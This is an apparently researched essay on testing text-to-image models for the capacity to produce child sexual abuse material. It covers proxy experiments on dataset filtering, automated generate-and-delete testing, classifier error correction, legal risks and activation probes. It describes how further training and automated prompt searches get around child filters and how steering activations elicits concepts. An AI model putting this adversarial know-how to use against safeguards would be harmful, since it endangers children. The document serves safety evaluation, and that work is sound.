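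In *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, an article from the lead researcher's institute, Koltermann (2026) estimates that filtering increases the number of attempts needed by up to about ten. This implies a baseline of about two attempts for CC3M.

We can work back from Q to a success rate. A Q of 12 means that 12 attempts are enough for a 95 per cent chance and 11 are not, so the success rate r satisfies

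(1 − r)^12 ≤ 0.05 < (1 − r)^11

which puts r between 22 and 24 per cent. For the LAION-Face model's Q of 9, the range is 28 to 31 per cent. A Q of 2 requires a rate of at least 78 per cent. On CC3M, then, removing 94 per cent of the pictures of children cut the success rate by roughly 70 to 77 per cent.

The filter lowered raters' confidence by 2.4 points on CC3M and 2.1 on LAION-Face under simple prompting, after the team adjusted for picture quality and style. But at ten seconds a picture, 12 attempts take two minutes, which is far shorter than the 20 years the paper gives as an example of a secure period.

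Q is less exact than it looks because the success rate is an average over ratings. If raters always agreed, a rate of 23 per cent would mean that about one picture in four showed a child wearing glasses. But the rate could also be 23 per cent if raters disagreed about every picture, in which case a lenient viewer might accept the first picture and a strict one might reject them all. The raters sometimes disagreed, so the results fall between these cases, and a single user with fixed standards could need more or fewer than 12 attempts.

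The average also covers 900 different descriptions, each used for only one picture on the filtered models. Some descriptions presumably work much better than others, so a person who had found a good one would need fewer attempts.

### The children looked older

Filtering changed how old the children in the pictures looked, as well as how often children appeared. After the statistical adjustment, filtering made children generated with simple prompting look 7.9 years older on CC3M and 7.3 years older on LAION-Face. Automated prompting reduced the gap to about six and a half years. Further training on pictures of children reduced it to 2.6 years on CC3M and 3.3 years on LAION-Face.

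These figures probably understate the shift, because they cover only pictures that raters accepted as showing a child. If the model drew someone who looked 30, that picture counted as a failure and was left out of the age comparison. In one of the paper's examples, the unfiltered CC3M model was given a description of a baby and drew a person whom raters put at 0 to 1 year old. With the same description and starting noise, the filtered model drew someone they put at 25 to 35. After further training, it drew someone they put at 1 to 5.

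A likely explanation is that the filter catches small children more reliably than teenagers, so the children it misses are older on average.

The age shift affects how to interpret Q, because Q counts anyone under 18 as a success. A filtered model with a Q of 12 for "any child" would probably need more attempts to depict a seven-year-old. Creţu and colleagues included age because earlier research found that offenders differ in the ages they prefer, and because some US states punish offences involving younger children more severely. Digital Trends' *AI-generated child abuse images are surging* (2026) reports that most of the AI-made images the IWF flagged in the first half of 2026 showed girls, mostly aged 7 to 13. The filtered models' average age of about 15 is above that range, while the averages after further training, 11.3 and 9.9, are within it.

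Measured by Q alone, further training saved an adversary about nine attempts on CC3M, or a minute and a half. It also reversed most of the age shift, which probably matters more to a developer who relies on the filter.

Filtering sometimes changed the pictures' style too. On CC3M, when the prompt had no style term, the filtered model with further training had about five times the unfiltered model's odds of producing a picture that looked like a doll or an artwork, though this estimate is very imprecise. Such an effect could make a model less attractive to an offender who wants realism, but the paper cites research suggesting that others may prefer fictional pictures in the hope of avoiding prosecution.

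### What the automated search cost

The Q values of 9 and 7 for automated prompting are not directly comparable with the 12 and 9 for simple prompting, because each automated attempt was a search that generated 200 candidate pictures. Software then picked one that it had labelled as a child wearing glasses, and the raters saw only that one. Making nine attempts therefore requires generating 1,800 pictures, unless the adversary reuses a prompt that an earlier search found. The search saves a person from having to invent prompts, but it doesn't obviously save computing time.

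These Q values also imply a low rate of agreement between human raters and the software, which the paper does not emphasise. The software had labelled every picture in this group as a success, but only 28 to 31 per cent of human ratings agreed for CC3M, and 35 to 39 per cent for LAION-Face. Some of this gap is expected, because a search that optimises against software tends to find pictures that the software mislabels. Still, relying on the software's labels alone would have made the filtered models look far more capable than people judged them to be.

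### Particular children

Offenders also adapt models to reproduce one child's likeness. To test whether filtering prevents this, the team adapted filtered and unfiltered models to three child actors who had become famous too recently to appear by name in the training data. It found no significant difference between the two in how often the pictures showed a child wearing glasses or how often raters could recognise the actor.

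This part of the study was small, with five raters judging 120 pictures. All five came from within the research group, because the team thought it unethical to show identifiable children to strangers without consent. On CC3M, filtering lowered confidence in the glasses picture by an estimated 0.36 points, and the margin of error allows a fall of about 0.8. The data can't rule out a modest effect, but they count against one near the 2.4 points that filtering achieved under simple prompting. The result makes sense, since photographs of a child supply most of what the filter was meant to remove.

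Even a proxy as innocent as glasses can raise ethical problems when the child is real. The team took a few public photographs from each actor's social media. It later wrote that buying stock photographs might have been better and that consent from the child and a parent would have been ideal, and it promised to delete the adapted models.

### Side effects that could mislead a tester

The researchers also prompted the models for images of mothers, women and playgrounds. Koltermann reports that the unfiltered models often drew a mother with a baby, and that the babies disappeared after filtering. The mothers also looked about 12 years older on CC3M and nine years older on LAION-Face. The filtered LAION-Face model was also much worse at generating playgrounds, probably because a dataset containing only pictures with faces has few playgrounds without children. Another filter with fewer false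 alarms removed some of these side effects but introduced others.

A developer who checked only everyday requests would have seen that babies no longer appeared in the images and might have concluded that the filter had worked. But people who deliberately asked the same models for a child still succeeded about a quarter of the time.

### Are glasses a good stand-in?

Creţu and colleagues give two reasons for choosing glasses. Glasses raise no ethical concerns, and like nudity they can affect how recognisable a person is and whether viewers take that person for a child. The second reason is about how people judge a finished picture, so it doesn't establish that a model can draw the two combinations equally easily.

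Glasses affect only the face in a picture. The prohibited content involves bodies, poses and often more than one person, and a picture can be CSAM even when no face is visible. A model might learn from the pictures a filter missed to draw children's faces well but their bodies badly, and this experiment would not reveal the difference. Using LAION-Face makes the problem worse, because its pictures were bound to teach faces better than anything else.

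The filter was meant to catch all children, with or without glasses, but it missed at least 9,800 in CC3M, presumably including some with glasses. The filtered models may therefore have been trained on images of children wearing glasses, so the experiment doesn't isolate composition as cleanly as the studies with coloured shapes did. In this respect, the experiment probably makes the real target look easier to generate than it is.

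In at least one respect, the experiment may understate what some offenders' models can do. The team did its further training on ordinary pictures of children, whereas some offenders train models on abuse material, which teaches the prohibited combination directly. The experiment deliberately models an adversary who makes less effort.

The study depends on the hypothesis that results for glasses carry over to CSAM, and Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot confirm it. Confirming it would require the direct test they were trying to avoid.

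Part of the finding does not depend on that hypothesis. A child filter protects by leaving the model unable to depict children, or at least very bad at it. The filtered models depicted children in roughly a quarter of attempts, so this filter failed to do that, whether or not the children wore glasses. A developer could still argue that sexual content is much harder than glasses to combine with a weakened concept of "child". That may be true, given how unevenly small diffusion models combine concepts, but the developer would need evidence, and this experiment provides none for or against it.

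These numbers shouldn't be applied to CSAM, because the figure of ten extra attempts comes from a proxy that the unfiltered model could already produce almost on demand. Suppose an unfiltered model produced the real target once in 100 attempts, which gives a Q of 299. If filtering cut that rate to a quarter, about the same proportion as on CC3M, Q would rise to about 1,200. The extra 900 attempts would take two and a half hours at ten seconds each.

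Even the proportion may be wrong, because the unfiltered CC3M model succeeded so often that it had little room to do better, which can hide part of a filter's effect. The filter reduced the adversary's odds of success (successes divided by failures) at least elevenfold. Applying that reduction to the same invented model gives a Q of about 3,300, or nine hours. All these times are far short of 20 years, but they are illustrations, and the true figure for CSAM could be lower or much higher.

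### Small models and larger datasets

Creţu and colleagues trained each of their models for about five days on four graphics processors, at a resolution of 256 by 256 pixels. Stable Diffusion's developers used hundreds of graphics processors and billions of pictures, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores better on a standard measure of picture quality. Creţu and colleagues argue that the gap in quality matters little because they compare filtered and unfiltered versions of the same small model, and even the small models can draw recognisable children. This argument holds for the comparison but is weaker for the absolute values of Q, since a better model might succeed more often with or without a filter.

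The team expects filtering to protect larger models even less. If a filter misses a fixed share of the pictures of children, a larger dataset will contain more missed pictures, and models trained on more data also tend to generalise better. The team therefore treats the CC3M results as an upper limit on the task's difficulty for models trained on larger datasets.

The two collections fit this prediction, since filtered LAION-Face had more leftover pictures of children and the model trained on it had a lower Q. But the collections don't differ only in size. The filter missed twice as large a share of the children in LAION-Face, and the pictures there all show faces. The team estimates that leftover children made up about 0.6 per cent of the filtered CC3M data and 2 per cent of the filtered LAION-Face data. Two datasets are too few to tell whether the number or the share of leftover pictures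 matters. If the share matters most, the same filter might protect about as well on a dataset a thousand times larger. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that success dropped sharply below about 1 per cent of the training pictures, which gives this possibility some support.

The prediction also assumes that the larger developer's filter misses the same share of children. A company that could afford to check pictures by hand might remove more of them, and nobody has published a comparable test of a commercial model trained that way. The study also doesn't show how much its results would vary by chance, because the team trained only one model on each dataset with its main filter.

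## Generating, classifying and deleting outputs automatically

In the glasses experiment, people looked at 2,400 pictures and rated what they showed. For CSAM, that is the step testers most want to avoid, and one obvious idea is to have software do the looking:

1. The tester installs the model on a computer with no network connection and fixes the prompts and the number of attempts in advance.
2. The model generates an image, which stays in the computer's working memory.
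3. A classifier scores the image, and the program records whether the score exceeds a threshold.
4. The program erases the image before anyone can open or copy it.
5. At the end of the run, the tester receives only counts: how many attempts each prompt had, and how many the classifier flagged.

A developer could then measure success on the real target without exposing reviewers or building a collection that might leak. But this assumes that generating an image is legal if nobody sees or keeps it, and that a classifier can count rare images accurately.

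### Few published examples

No developer or researcher appears to have published results from running this procedure on requests for CSAM. This is unsurprising because, in many countries, the results would be evidence that they had broken the law.

Generating and classifying lawful content is common. *InGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba about a safety system for image generators, ran 10,000 prompts through five open-weight models and had another AI model label the results. The labelling model flagged between 22 and 94 per cent of the images from risky prompts, depending on the generator and the type of risk, and at most 3.2 per cent of those from any type of harmless prompt.

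Göller and Steinebach's study, the closest published work on apparent minors, used age estimators to sort its 400,000 images. The announcement by ATHENE (2026), the German cybersecurity research centre behind the study, doesn't mention deleting them.

Child-safety researchers mostly want to avoid generating outputs. Africa and colleagues object that any defence that needs a generated image risks producing CSAM. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) lists classifying models without generating outputs as an open problem, partly because a solution would spare moderators and investigators. Kale and colleagues come closest to proposing a version of the procedure by recommending research on auditing models before denoising is complete.

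### Scoring the latent instead of the picture

In this version, the program never runs the decoder. It can't simply score a half-finished latent, because noise hides most of the content, but at every step the network's output already implies a guess at the finished one. Many recent generators treat a latent at time t as a straight-line mix of noise (t = 0) and clean latent (t = 1). The network predicts a velocity v, which is the change needed to get from one to the other, so

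estimated clean latent = current latent + (1 − t) × v

At t = 0.4, for example, the program estimates the final latent by adding 60 per cent of the predicted velocity to the current one, which takes almost no extra computing. *InGuard* trains an image classifier on these estimates and reports that it performs nearly as well as a check on the finished image. When the classifier stops a generation, it saves at least half the denoising steps. It targets pornography, gore and certain copyrighted characters, not CSAM.

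Other systems use different signals. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a small probe to predict, from the estimated clean latent, the score an ordinary image check would give. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) classifies the noise the network predicts. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) uses the network's intermediate outputs after a few early steps, which already determine much of the final picture. These tools are designed to stop unsafe images or train safer models. A tester could use them to count unsafe generations instead, but would first need a version that recognises CSAM.

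Training a classifier on unfinished latents is awkward because the labels normally come from finished images. *FlowGuard* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) ran about 4,000 prompts through each generator and labelled every unfinished latent according to the image it became. A developer who used this method for CSAM would have to finish generating the illegal images to label the latents. A hotline that lawfully holds CSAM could perhaps convert existing files into latents instead. *InGuard* trains first on latents converted from photographs, then on latents from real generations, because the two kinds can differ.

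Detectors also lose accuracy on unfamiliar generators. At step 20 of 50, Yang and colleagues' detector caught 88 to 94 per cent of unsafe images from the five generators used in training, but 65 to 87 per cent from four others. This may matter less for adapters, because Africa and colleagues found that 87 per cent of the adapters whose base model they could identify were built on two model families, FLUX and SDXL.

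### Does deletion cure the offence?

Deleting an image can end possession of it but can't undo its production. In the United States and Britain, the production offence is complete once the image exists.

The US defence for people who promptly destroy fewer than three images covers only possession, so it wouldn't answer a production charge. A run of 1,000 attempts with a 1 per cent success rate would also make ten images, above the limit, though a tester could argue that the program never held more than one at a time. England's narrow exception for making an image doesn't depend on how long the image lasts.

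Having nobody look at the outputs doesn't help much either, because the production offences depend on what the person knew, and someone who sets up a program to count CSAM can hardly say they expected none.

German law may treat the production of abuse images differently from British law. heise online's *Abuse images via AI* reports that German law prohibits distributing, acquiring and possessing these images, and that a state justice minister feared merely producing them with AI could go unpunished. If the minister was right, quick deletion would reduce a tester's legal risk more in Germany than in Britain. But the image would still exist briefly, and ATHENE warns that even unintentional possession can be an offence in Germany.

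Skipping the decoder is also a weak defence, because US and British law cover data that could be converted into an image. Yang and colleagues showed that conversion can be easy by replacing the decoder with a linear formula, fitted on as few as 100 pairs of latents and images, which produced recognisable pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. Their detector works on these pictures, so a tester who used it would still be making small images. In an example from *InGuard*, the estimated clean latent decodes into a recognisable scene by the third or fourth of nine steps.

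A tester could stop earlier, when the latent is still mostly noise, but the classifier would then make more mistakes. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, rose from about 0.75 at the noisiest steps to 0.95 at the end. The latents that can be classified most reliably are therefore also the easiest for a prosecutor to call images. Courts don't seem to have ruled on half-finished latents. Even a favourable ruling might not protect testers, because sending the prompt may already be a criminal attempt.

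Automatic deletion can also conflict with reporting duties. The Technology Coalition says that companies must report illegal content that surfaces during red teaming to NCMEC or the relevant authority, and Kale and colleagues note that US law also imposes retention obligations. A program that deletes every output also deletes any material the company would have to report or retain. The company could say that it never became aware of any particular image, but that claim would be harder to believe if its results table showed 40 flagged outputs.

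### How well software recognises children

Even if the law allowed the procedure, the counts would only be as accurate as the classifier. The best public evidence comes from Creţu and colleagues, who compared more than 20 automated ways of detecting children before choosing a filter for the glasses experiment. Some methods estimated age from faces or bodies, some asked a vision-language model whether the picture showed a child, and some searched the caption for words about children.

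The researchers tested them on 1,675 images with children and 8,262 without from CC3M, and on a smaller set from LAION-Face. The table shows the method of each type that caught the most children:

| Dataset | What the detector used | Children caught | Other images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| CC3M | Image | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| CC3M | Image and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% |
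| LAION-Face | Caption | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| LAION-Face | Image | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| LAION-Face | Image and caption | 92.4% | 13.3% |

The detector that caught 93.9 per cent looked for any of 556 terms anywhere in the caption, so it would flag "celebration" because the word contains "brat". This was tolerable for cleaning a dataset, where a false alarm removes one training picture. In a generation test, the closest equivalent to a caption is the prompt. If the prompt mentions a child, this detector would flag every output, including pictures of adults or furniture, so the image-only figures are a better guide to what a tester could achieve.

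The benchmark results may still be too optimistic, because the pictures came from web datasets and were not generated. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025) notes that most methods for detecting minors find a face and then estimate its age, which doesn't work when a picture shows no face. Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues (2026) found a different weakness in vision-language models, which tend to identify the person and recall that person's age instead of judging it from the picture. These models appear robust on benchmarks full of celebrities, but make large errors when they mistake an ordinary person for a famous one. Recalling an age also cannot work for a generated face that belongs to no real person.

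Detection rates also depend on the test images. Creţu and colleagues point out that another team reported 99 per cent detection with a vision-language model, but tested it only on pictures of children whose captions contained certain child-related words, and didn't count fictional children.

All these detectors look for a child, which is only one part of CSAM. A tester could add a detector for sexual content and count only the images that both flag. That would remove many false alarms if most outputs were innocent. But prompts meant to elicit CSAM would probably produce many explicit pictures of adults, which only the child detector could rule out, and age estimates are least reliable for young-looking adults.

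### Correcting the count

If a tester knows how often a classifier errs, simple algebra can correct the total. Let r be the true share of outputs that show the target, and f the share that the classifier flags. TPR (true positive rate) is the share of targets it catches, and FPR (false positive rate) is the share of other images it wrongly flags. The flagged images are the targets it caught plus its false alarms:

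f = r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR

Solving for r gives

r = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 outputs are true targets and that the classifier, as in the benchmark, catches 93.9 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 35 per cent of other outputs. It would flag about nine of the ten targets and 347 of the other 990 outputs, or about 356 in total. Applying the formula to that total gives the true rate of 1 per cent. But a model that produced no targets would still get about 350 flags, and the total varies by about 15 either way through chance alone.

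| True targets in 1,000 outputs | Expected flags, image-and-caption detector | Expected flags, image-only detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 109 |
| 10 | 356 | 117 |
| 100 | 409 | 186 |
| 300 | 527 | 340 |

The bottom rows show that the method could work for a model that produces the target often. If 30 per cent of outputs were the target, the corrected estimate from the image-and-caption detector would usually be within about five percentage points of the true rate. That is precise enough to show that a model is dangerous, but the test would generate about 300 illegal images.

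For rare targets, small mistakes in the assumed error rates cause errors as large as the rate being estimated. If the false positive rate is really 34 per cent, 356 flags imply a true rate of 2.7 per cent. If it is 36 per cent, the formula gives a negative number. Either value is possible, because an estimate from the benchmark's 8,262 images has a margin of error of about one percentage point.

Generating more outputs reduces the random variation but not this uncertainty. With a million outputs and the image-only detector, a true rate of 1 per cent could still be estimated at about 0.1 to 1.9 per cent, even if the detector performs exactly as well on generated pictures as on web photographs.

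A useful classifier would need far fewer false alarms. If one output in 100 is a target and the classifier catches 90 per cent of targets, its false positive rate must be below about 0.9 per cent for most flags to be correct. If one output in 10,000 is a target, the limit is about 0.009 per cent. Even if a perfect classifier flagged nothing, the test would only put an upper bound on how often the generator produces targets, as any test that finds none does.

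### Errors that nobody can check

Testers normally check an unreliable classifier by looking at samples. A reviewer who opened the 117 images flagged by the image-only detector would find that about nine were correctly flagged, and a sample of unflagged images would show how often the detector misses. Once the program has deleted everything, the tester can't tell whether 117 flags mean that the model is capable or that the classifier performs poorly on its drawing style.

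In the glasses experiment, raters mostly disagreed with the software's labels on the pictures from automated prompting. The team found this out only because it had kept the pictures. Companies also use human checks in their everyday operations. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says that trained experts review possible abuse after a classifier flags it.

A tester could keep each image's classifier score instead of only the total number flagged, which would show whether the flagged images were near the threshold. The tester could also run the classifier on images the same model generates from lawful prompts and check the results by hand. Images of clothed children and clearly older adults would show how well the classifier judges age in generated images, but not how well it performs on prohibited ones.

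CSAM classifiers are difficult to validate on real targets because they have to detect new material. Hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, can't detect an image that a model has just made. Africa and colleagues note that developers rarely disclose their benchmarks, even for existing material. A classifier that does well on older photographs may do worse on a new generator's output, and the obvious way to find out is to generate and label the prohibited images.

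### False alarms in video

Video makes the false-alarm problem worse. A five-second clip at 24 frames a second has 120 frames, and a program that flags the clip if any frame looks illegal has 120 chances to be wrong. If errors are independent and the false positive rate is 1 per cent per frame, the program would flag 70 per cent of harmless clips. At the image-only detector's rate of 10.9 per cent, it would flag 68 per cent even if it checked only ten frames per clip.

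Errors in neighbouring frames aren't independent, since a classifier that misjudges someone's age in one frame will probably do so in the next. The 1 per cent detector's true error rate for a whole clip is therefore between 1 and 70 per cent. That range is far too wide to use in the correction formula, so a tester needs error rates measured on complete clips.

The program could require several suspicious frames in a row, but it would then miss brief violations. A similar trade-off arises when a program scores latents at several denoising steps. Yang and colleagues stop a generation if the score at any checked step exceeds the threshold, so each extra check can catch more unsafe images but also add false alarms. Kale and colleagues say the assessment of text-to-video models is broadly unexplored.

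### Could authorised bodies validate the classifiers?

Supporters of automated testing could reply that most of these measurement problems come from a lack of validation, and that US police forces could lawfully do this validation, as could approved British laboratories once the testing defence is in place. An authorised body could generate a labelled set with each major model, run a classifier on it, and publish the two error rates without releasing any images. Kale and colleagues want governments to fund standards bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to create routes for public benchmarking of safety tools.

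Much of this work wouldn't require CSAM. When targets are rare, the corrected estimate depends mainly on the false positive rate, which testers measure on images that are not targets. If a classifier wrongly flags about 1 per cent of these images, testers would need roughly 38,000 of them to measure the rate to within 0.1 percentage points. The share of targets the classifier catches matters much less. If 1 per cent of outputs are targets and the classifier catches 90 per cent of them, assuming that it catches only 80 per cent would raise the estimate from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent.

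However, the images have to resemble what the test produces, so they would be explicit pictures of young-looking adults from the same generator. Göller and Steinebach's results suggest that some of these would be illegal, so it would be safest for an authorised body to make them. That body would also have to repeat the work as new models appear, because a classifier's accuracy can fall considerably on an unfamiliar generator.

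An organisation with permission to generate and keep CSAM has less need to delete it unseen. It could let software sort the outputs and have trained staff check a small sample, which would expose them to far less material than a full review. If it published the software's error rates, other testers could use them to correct their own counts, but they would still commit the production offence each time the generator produced CSAM.

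## Looking for concepts in a model's internal representations

Making an illegal picture is an offence even if it is quickly deleted, so some researchers want to learn what a generator can do without requesting such a picture. One way is to study the denoising network's activations while it processes lawful material. For example, if the activations differ reliably between pictures of children and pictures of adults, the network may have learned something it could use to draw a child.

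### Training a probe

The basic tool is a probe, a simple classifier that a tester trains on the activations while the model's own weights stay fixed. Suppose a tester wants to know whether Stable Diffusion 1.5 represents "wearing a hat":

1. The tester collects 2,000 ordinary photographs of people, half of them in hats.
2. The tester turns each photograph into a latent, adds a set amount of noise, runs the denoising network for one step, and records the activations at one layer.
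3. Averaging these over all positions in the picture leaves a list of numbers, x. In the middle of this network, the list has 1,280 entries.
4. The tester trains the probe on 1,600 of the photographs and measures its accuracy on the other 400.

A linear probe has one weight for each entry in x, plus a constant b:

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The term w · x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ turns this sum plus b into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a toy network has three activations, w is (2, −1, 0.5) and b is −1. For a photograph with activations (1.5, 0.4, 0.8), the total including b is 2.0, so the probe's estimated probability of a hat is 88 per cent. For one with activations (0.3, 0.9, 0.2), the total is −1.2 and the probability is 23 per cent.

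The weights w also define a direction, and moving the activations along it raises the probe's estimate. A cruder way to find a direction is to subtract the average activations without hats from the average with hats. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) uses both methods to look for biological concepts in a vision model that recognises individual animals.

Testing on 400 new photographs shows whether the probe has memorised the first 1,600, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts. If most of the hats appear outdoors, the probe could score well by detecting sky. It is safer to hold out a whole source of photographs, or one kind of hat, for testing.

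### Concept directions in image generators

Interest in such directions grew after Kwon, Jeong and Uh published *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* in 2022. They studied the U-Net, the type of network used in Stable Diffusion 1.5. A U-Net shrinks its input in stages to a narrow middle and then expands it again. They found that adding the right list of numbers to the activations in the middle, which they called h-space, changed a chosen attribute of the picture.

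Their editing method, which *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) describes, splits each denoising step into two terms:

next latent = √ᾱ × P(h + Δh) + D(h)

Here h is the activations in the middle of the network, Δh is the edit, P is the network's current estimate of the clean picture, D puts back some of the predicted noise, and ᾱ sets how much of the picture shows at the next step. The edit is applied only in the first term, and only during the steps that settle the picture's general content. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that a plain edit of a suitable size gives very similar pictures without the second run of the network that Kwon's method needs at every step.

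Later work found that many concepts have their own regions in these activations. In *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), different artists' styles form groups in h-space that stay separate as noise increases. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) examined ten concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 50 prompt templates in which only the concept word changed. Each concept occupied a coherent region halfway through generation.

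Newer generators such as FLUX use transformers, which have no narrow middle, so researchers have to search more widely. Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, asked FLUX.1-Dev for pictures of two objects, such as a car and a book, and the model sometimes left one out. They trained a separate probe for each of the network's 1,368 attention heads, the components that pass information between the words and the parts of the picture. Each probe used the activations attached to an object's word to predict whether that object would appear in the finished picture. The best probe was right 91.0 per cent of the time, and the top 300 all exceeded 80 per cent. Probes in the early layers did little better than chance.

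### Sparse features

A probe can find only a concept that somebody has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of features from the activations without labels. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the standard form:

f = S(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The first equation turns the activations x into a longer list of features f, and S sets all but the strongest to zero. The second approximates x from the few that remain. Each column of W₂ is a direction that may correspond to something recognisable, such as fur or a brick wall.

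*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on Stable Diffusion's text encoder and amplified single features to see how the pictures changed. There is much less work on video. *EraseSAE* (September 2026) describes itself as the first study of sparse autoencoders in text-to-video models. Standard sparse autoencoders flatten the activations into a single list and lose information about where and when things happen in a clip, so EraseSAE keeps the activations' layout in space and time.

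### From representing a concept to producing it

To infer capability from these results, a tester has to argue that the probe detects the concept itself and that the model can use what the probe detected to draw that concept. For CSAM, the tester must also show that the model can use two such concepts in one picture. There are reasons to doubt each part of this argument.

A probe may detect something correlated with a concept instead of the concept itself. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, horses, ponies and donkeys form a tight cluster, so a probe for one could easily respond to another. *CASL* (2026) warns that strong activations in image models often reflect a mixture of correlated attributes. A probe for "child" might respond to toys, school uniforms or short adults. Testing it on playgrounds without children and on adults holding toys would expose some of these errors.

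The information may also come from outside the denoising network. When a tester feeds in photographs, even an untrained network passes some of their content through to its activations. Testers should therefore also run the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. If the probe does equally well there, the result doesn't show what the real network learned. When the tester uses prompts, the text encoder supplies the concept. In the glasses experiment, where the filter left the encoder untouched, a probe might have detected "child" even if the denoising network had never trained on a picture of a child.

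A network can also represent something without using it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) tested this in language models, with concepts such as toxicity and sentiment. Removing the components that mattered only to the probe destroyed the probe's signal but usually left the model's output unchanged (in one of four sets of results, a quarter of the outputs changed). Removing the components that mattered only to the output changed the output every time and barely affected the probe. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *D-Scope* that being able to interpret a sparse feature in an image generator doesn't establish that the feature can control what the model generates.

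A model may represent two concepts without being able to combine them. Kale and colleagues trained diffusion models on separate photographs of people with blonde hair and people wearing glasses. Given enough training data, the models could generate blonde people wearing glasses without having seen an example. But Sethi and colleagues' models failed at some new combinations, so a tester can't predict from accurate probes for two concepts whether a model can combine them.

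An image generator can be much worse at drawing several objects together than its ability with single objects suggests. When asked for two objects, FLUX drew both 81 per cent of the time. If each object appeared independently, that would imply a 90 per cent chance per object and a 53 per cent chance of drawing all six when asked for six, but FLUX did so only 18 per cent of the time. Crowded scenes are harder to draw than one person with two attributes, so this result probably overstates the difficulty for CSAM.

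All these problems can make a successful probe look more alarming than it should. A failed probe can be falsely reassuring, because it may have missed a concept that the model does represent. For example, a probe of only the early layers of FLUX would have found almost no sign of whether an object was going to appear. A concept may also be present in a form that no linear formula can pick out.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) gives an example from language models. Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Some of them failed to report particular hidden concepts, yet linear probes could identify those concepts from the activations, even when the conversation was about something else. An auditor who relied on the oracle alone could have concluded that the concepts were absent.

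Testers can partly guard against this with a positive control, which is easy to run for lawful concepts. They first run the same procedure on a generator that clearly can draw children, and interpret the probe's failure on other generators only if it succeeds on this one.

### What causal tests add

A probe shows only that some activations vary with a concept. To find out whether they affect the output, a researcher changes them and observes the result. The researcher can remove them, add to them along a direction (steering), or swap them between two runs. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) swapped activations in a video generator and found that certain middle layers strongly influenced the outcome.

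Baek and colleagues used steering to make FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 include objects that they would otherwise leave out:

| Objects requested | FLUX, unaltered | FLUX, steered | SD 3.5, unaltered | SD 3.5, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 81% | 92% | 82% | 89% |
| Three | 63% | 71% | 72% | 80% |
| Four | 44% | 64% | 59% | 68% |
| Five | 29% | 40% | 38% | 46% |
| Six | 18% | 40% | 24% | 35% |

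FLUX succeeded with six objects more than twice as often, with no change to its weights. As in Park and colleagues' results with small blue circles, the models could do more than their responses to plain prompts suggested.

When Baek and colleagues steered the activations towards the pattern that marks an object as missing, the object became more likely to appear. Their explanation is that the network compensates more strongly when the signal of omission is stronger. Whatever the mechanism, someone who had seen only the probe results might have expected the opposite, which is a good reason not to infer a direction's effect from its correlations.

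A causal test normally requires an output, and steering a model towards the prohibited concept is another way of trying to generate it. Adding a "child" direction while the model generates adult sexual content would have the same aim as typing the request and carry much the same legal risk, even if the tester stopped before the decoder produced an image.

Some methods for choosing the inputs used to measure activations start with random inputs and optimise them to best separate harmful models from harmless ones. Suriyakumar and colleagues chose not to try this, because the optimisation might arrive at inputs that generate CSAM, and running it might count as intent to generate it.

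Testers can still steer towards one lawful part at a time, for example by adding a child to a picture of an empty playground. This would show that the model can use its representation of children when generating images. They can also steer towards harmless pairs, such as hats and glasses. Kale and colleagues suggest finding the neurons that let a model combine adult content with children and reducing their activation. But testers could confirm that this worked only by trying to produce the combination.

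### The labelling problem

A probe learns from labelled examples, and almost nobody may legally hold such examples of CSAM. Kale and colleagues note that most work on explaining image models through concepts requires researchers to access and generate pictures. Baek and colleagues, for instance, got their labels by running automatic detectors on finished pictures. They couldn't label the pictures earlier instead, because labels taken from the first steps of generation agreed with the final picture only 41 per cent of the time. Another method audits adapters without generating images, but Suriyakumar and colleagues rejected it because it needs a few example pictures of the target concept.

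Sparse autoencoders train without labels, but someone still has to find out what each feature means, usually by looking at the pictures that activate it most. Xu and colleagues avoid annotating features one by one by matching written descriptions to a visual summary of each feature. But an autoencoder trained only on lawful pictures would be unlikely to learn a separate feature for the prohibited combination.

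Researchers can therefore only test for the two concepts separately, by training one probe on ordinary pictures of children and another on lawful adult content. If both probes succeed, the result resembles a failure on Thorn's two checks and leaves the same doubt about whether the model can combine the concepts. Refusals and output filters can't hide what a probe detects, as they can with Thorn's checks. But a successful probe doesn't prove that the model can draw a child, as a generated picture would.

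Some organisations could train a probe on real CSAM. Hotlines and police forces hold it lawfully, and Kale and colleagues report that companies may in certain cases extract embeddings (numerical summaries) from CSAM found on their own platforms to train detectors. A hotline could add noise to its existing files and record a generator's activations, much as in the hat example. The probe would work only for that generator, because activations have different meanings in other models. The hotline would have to repeat the work for each one.

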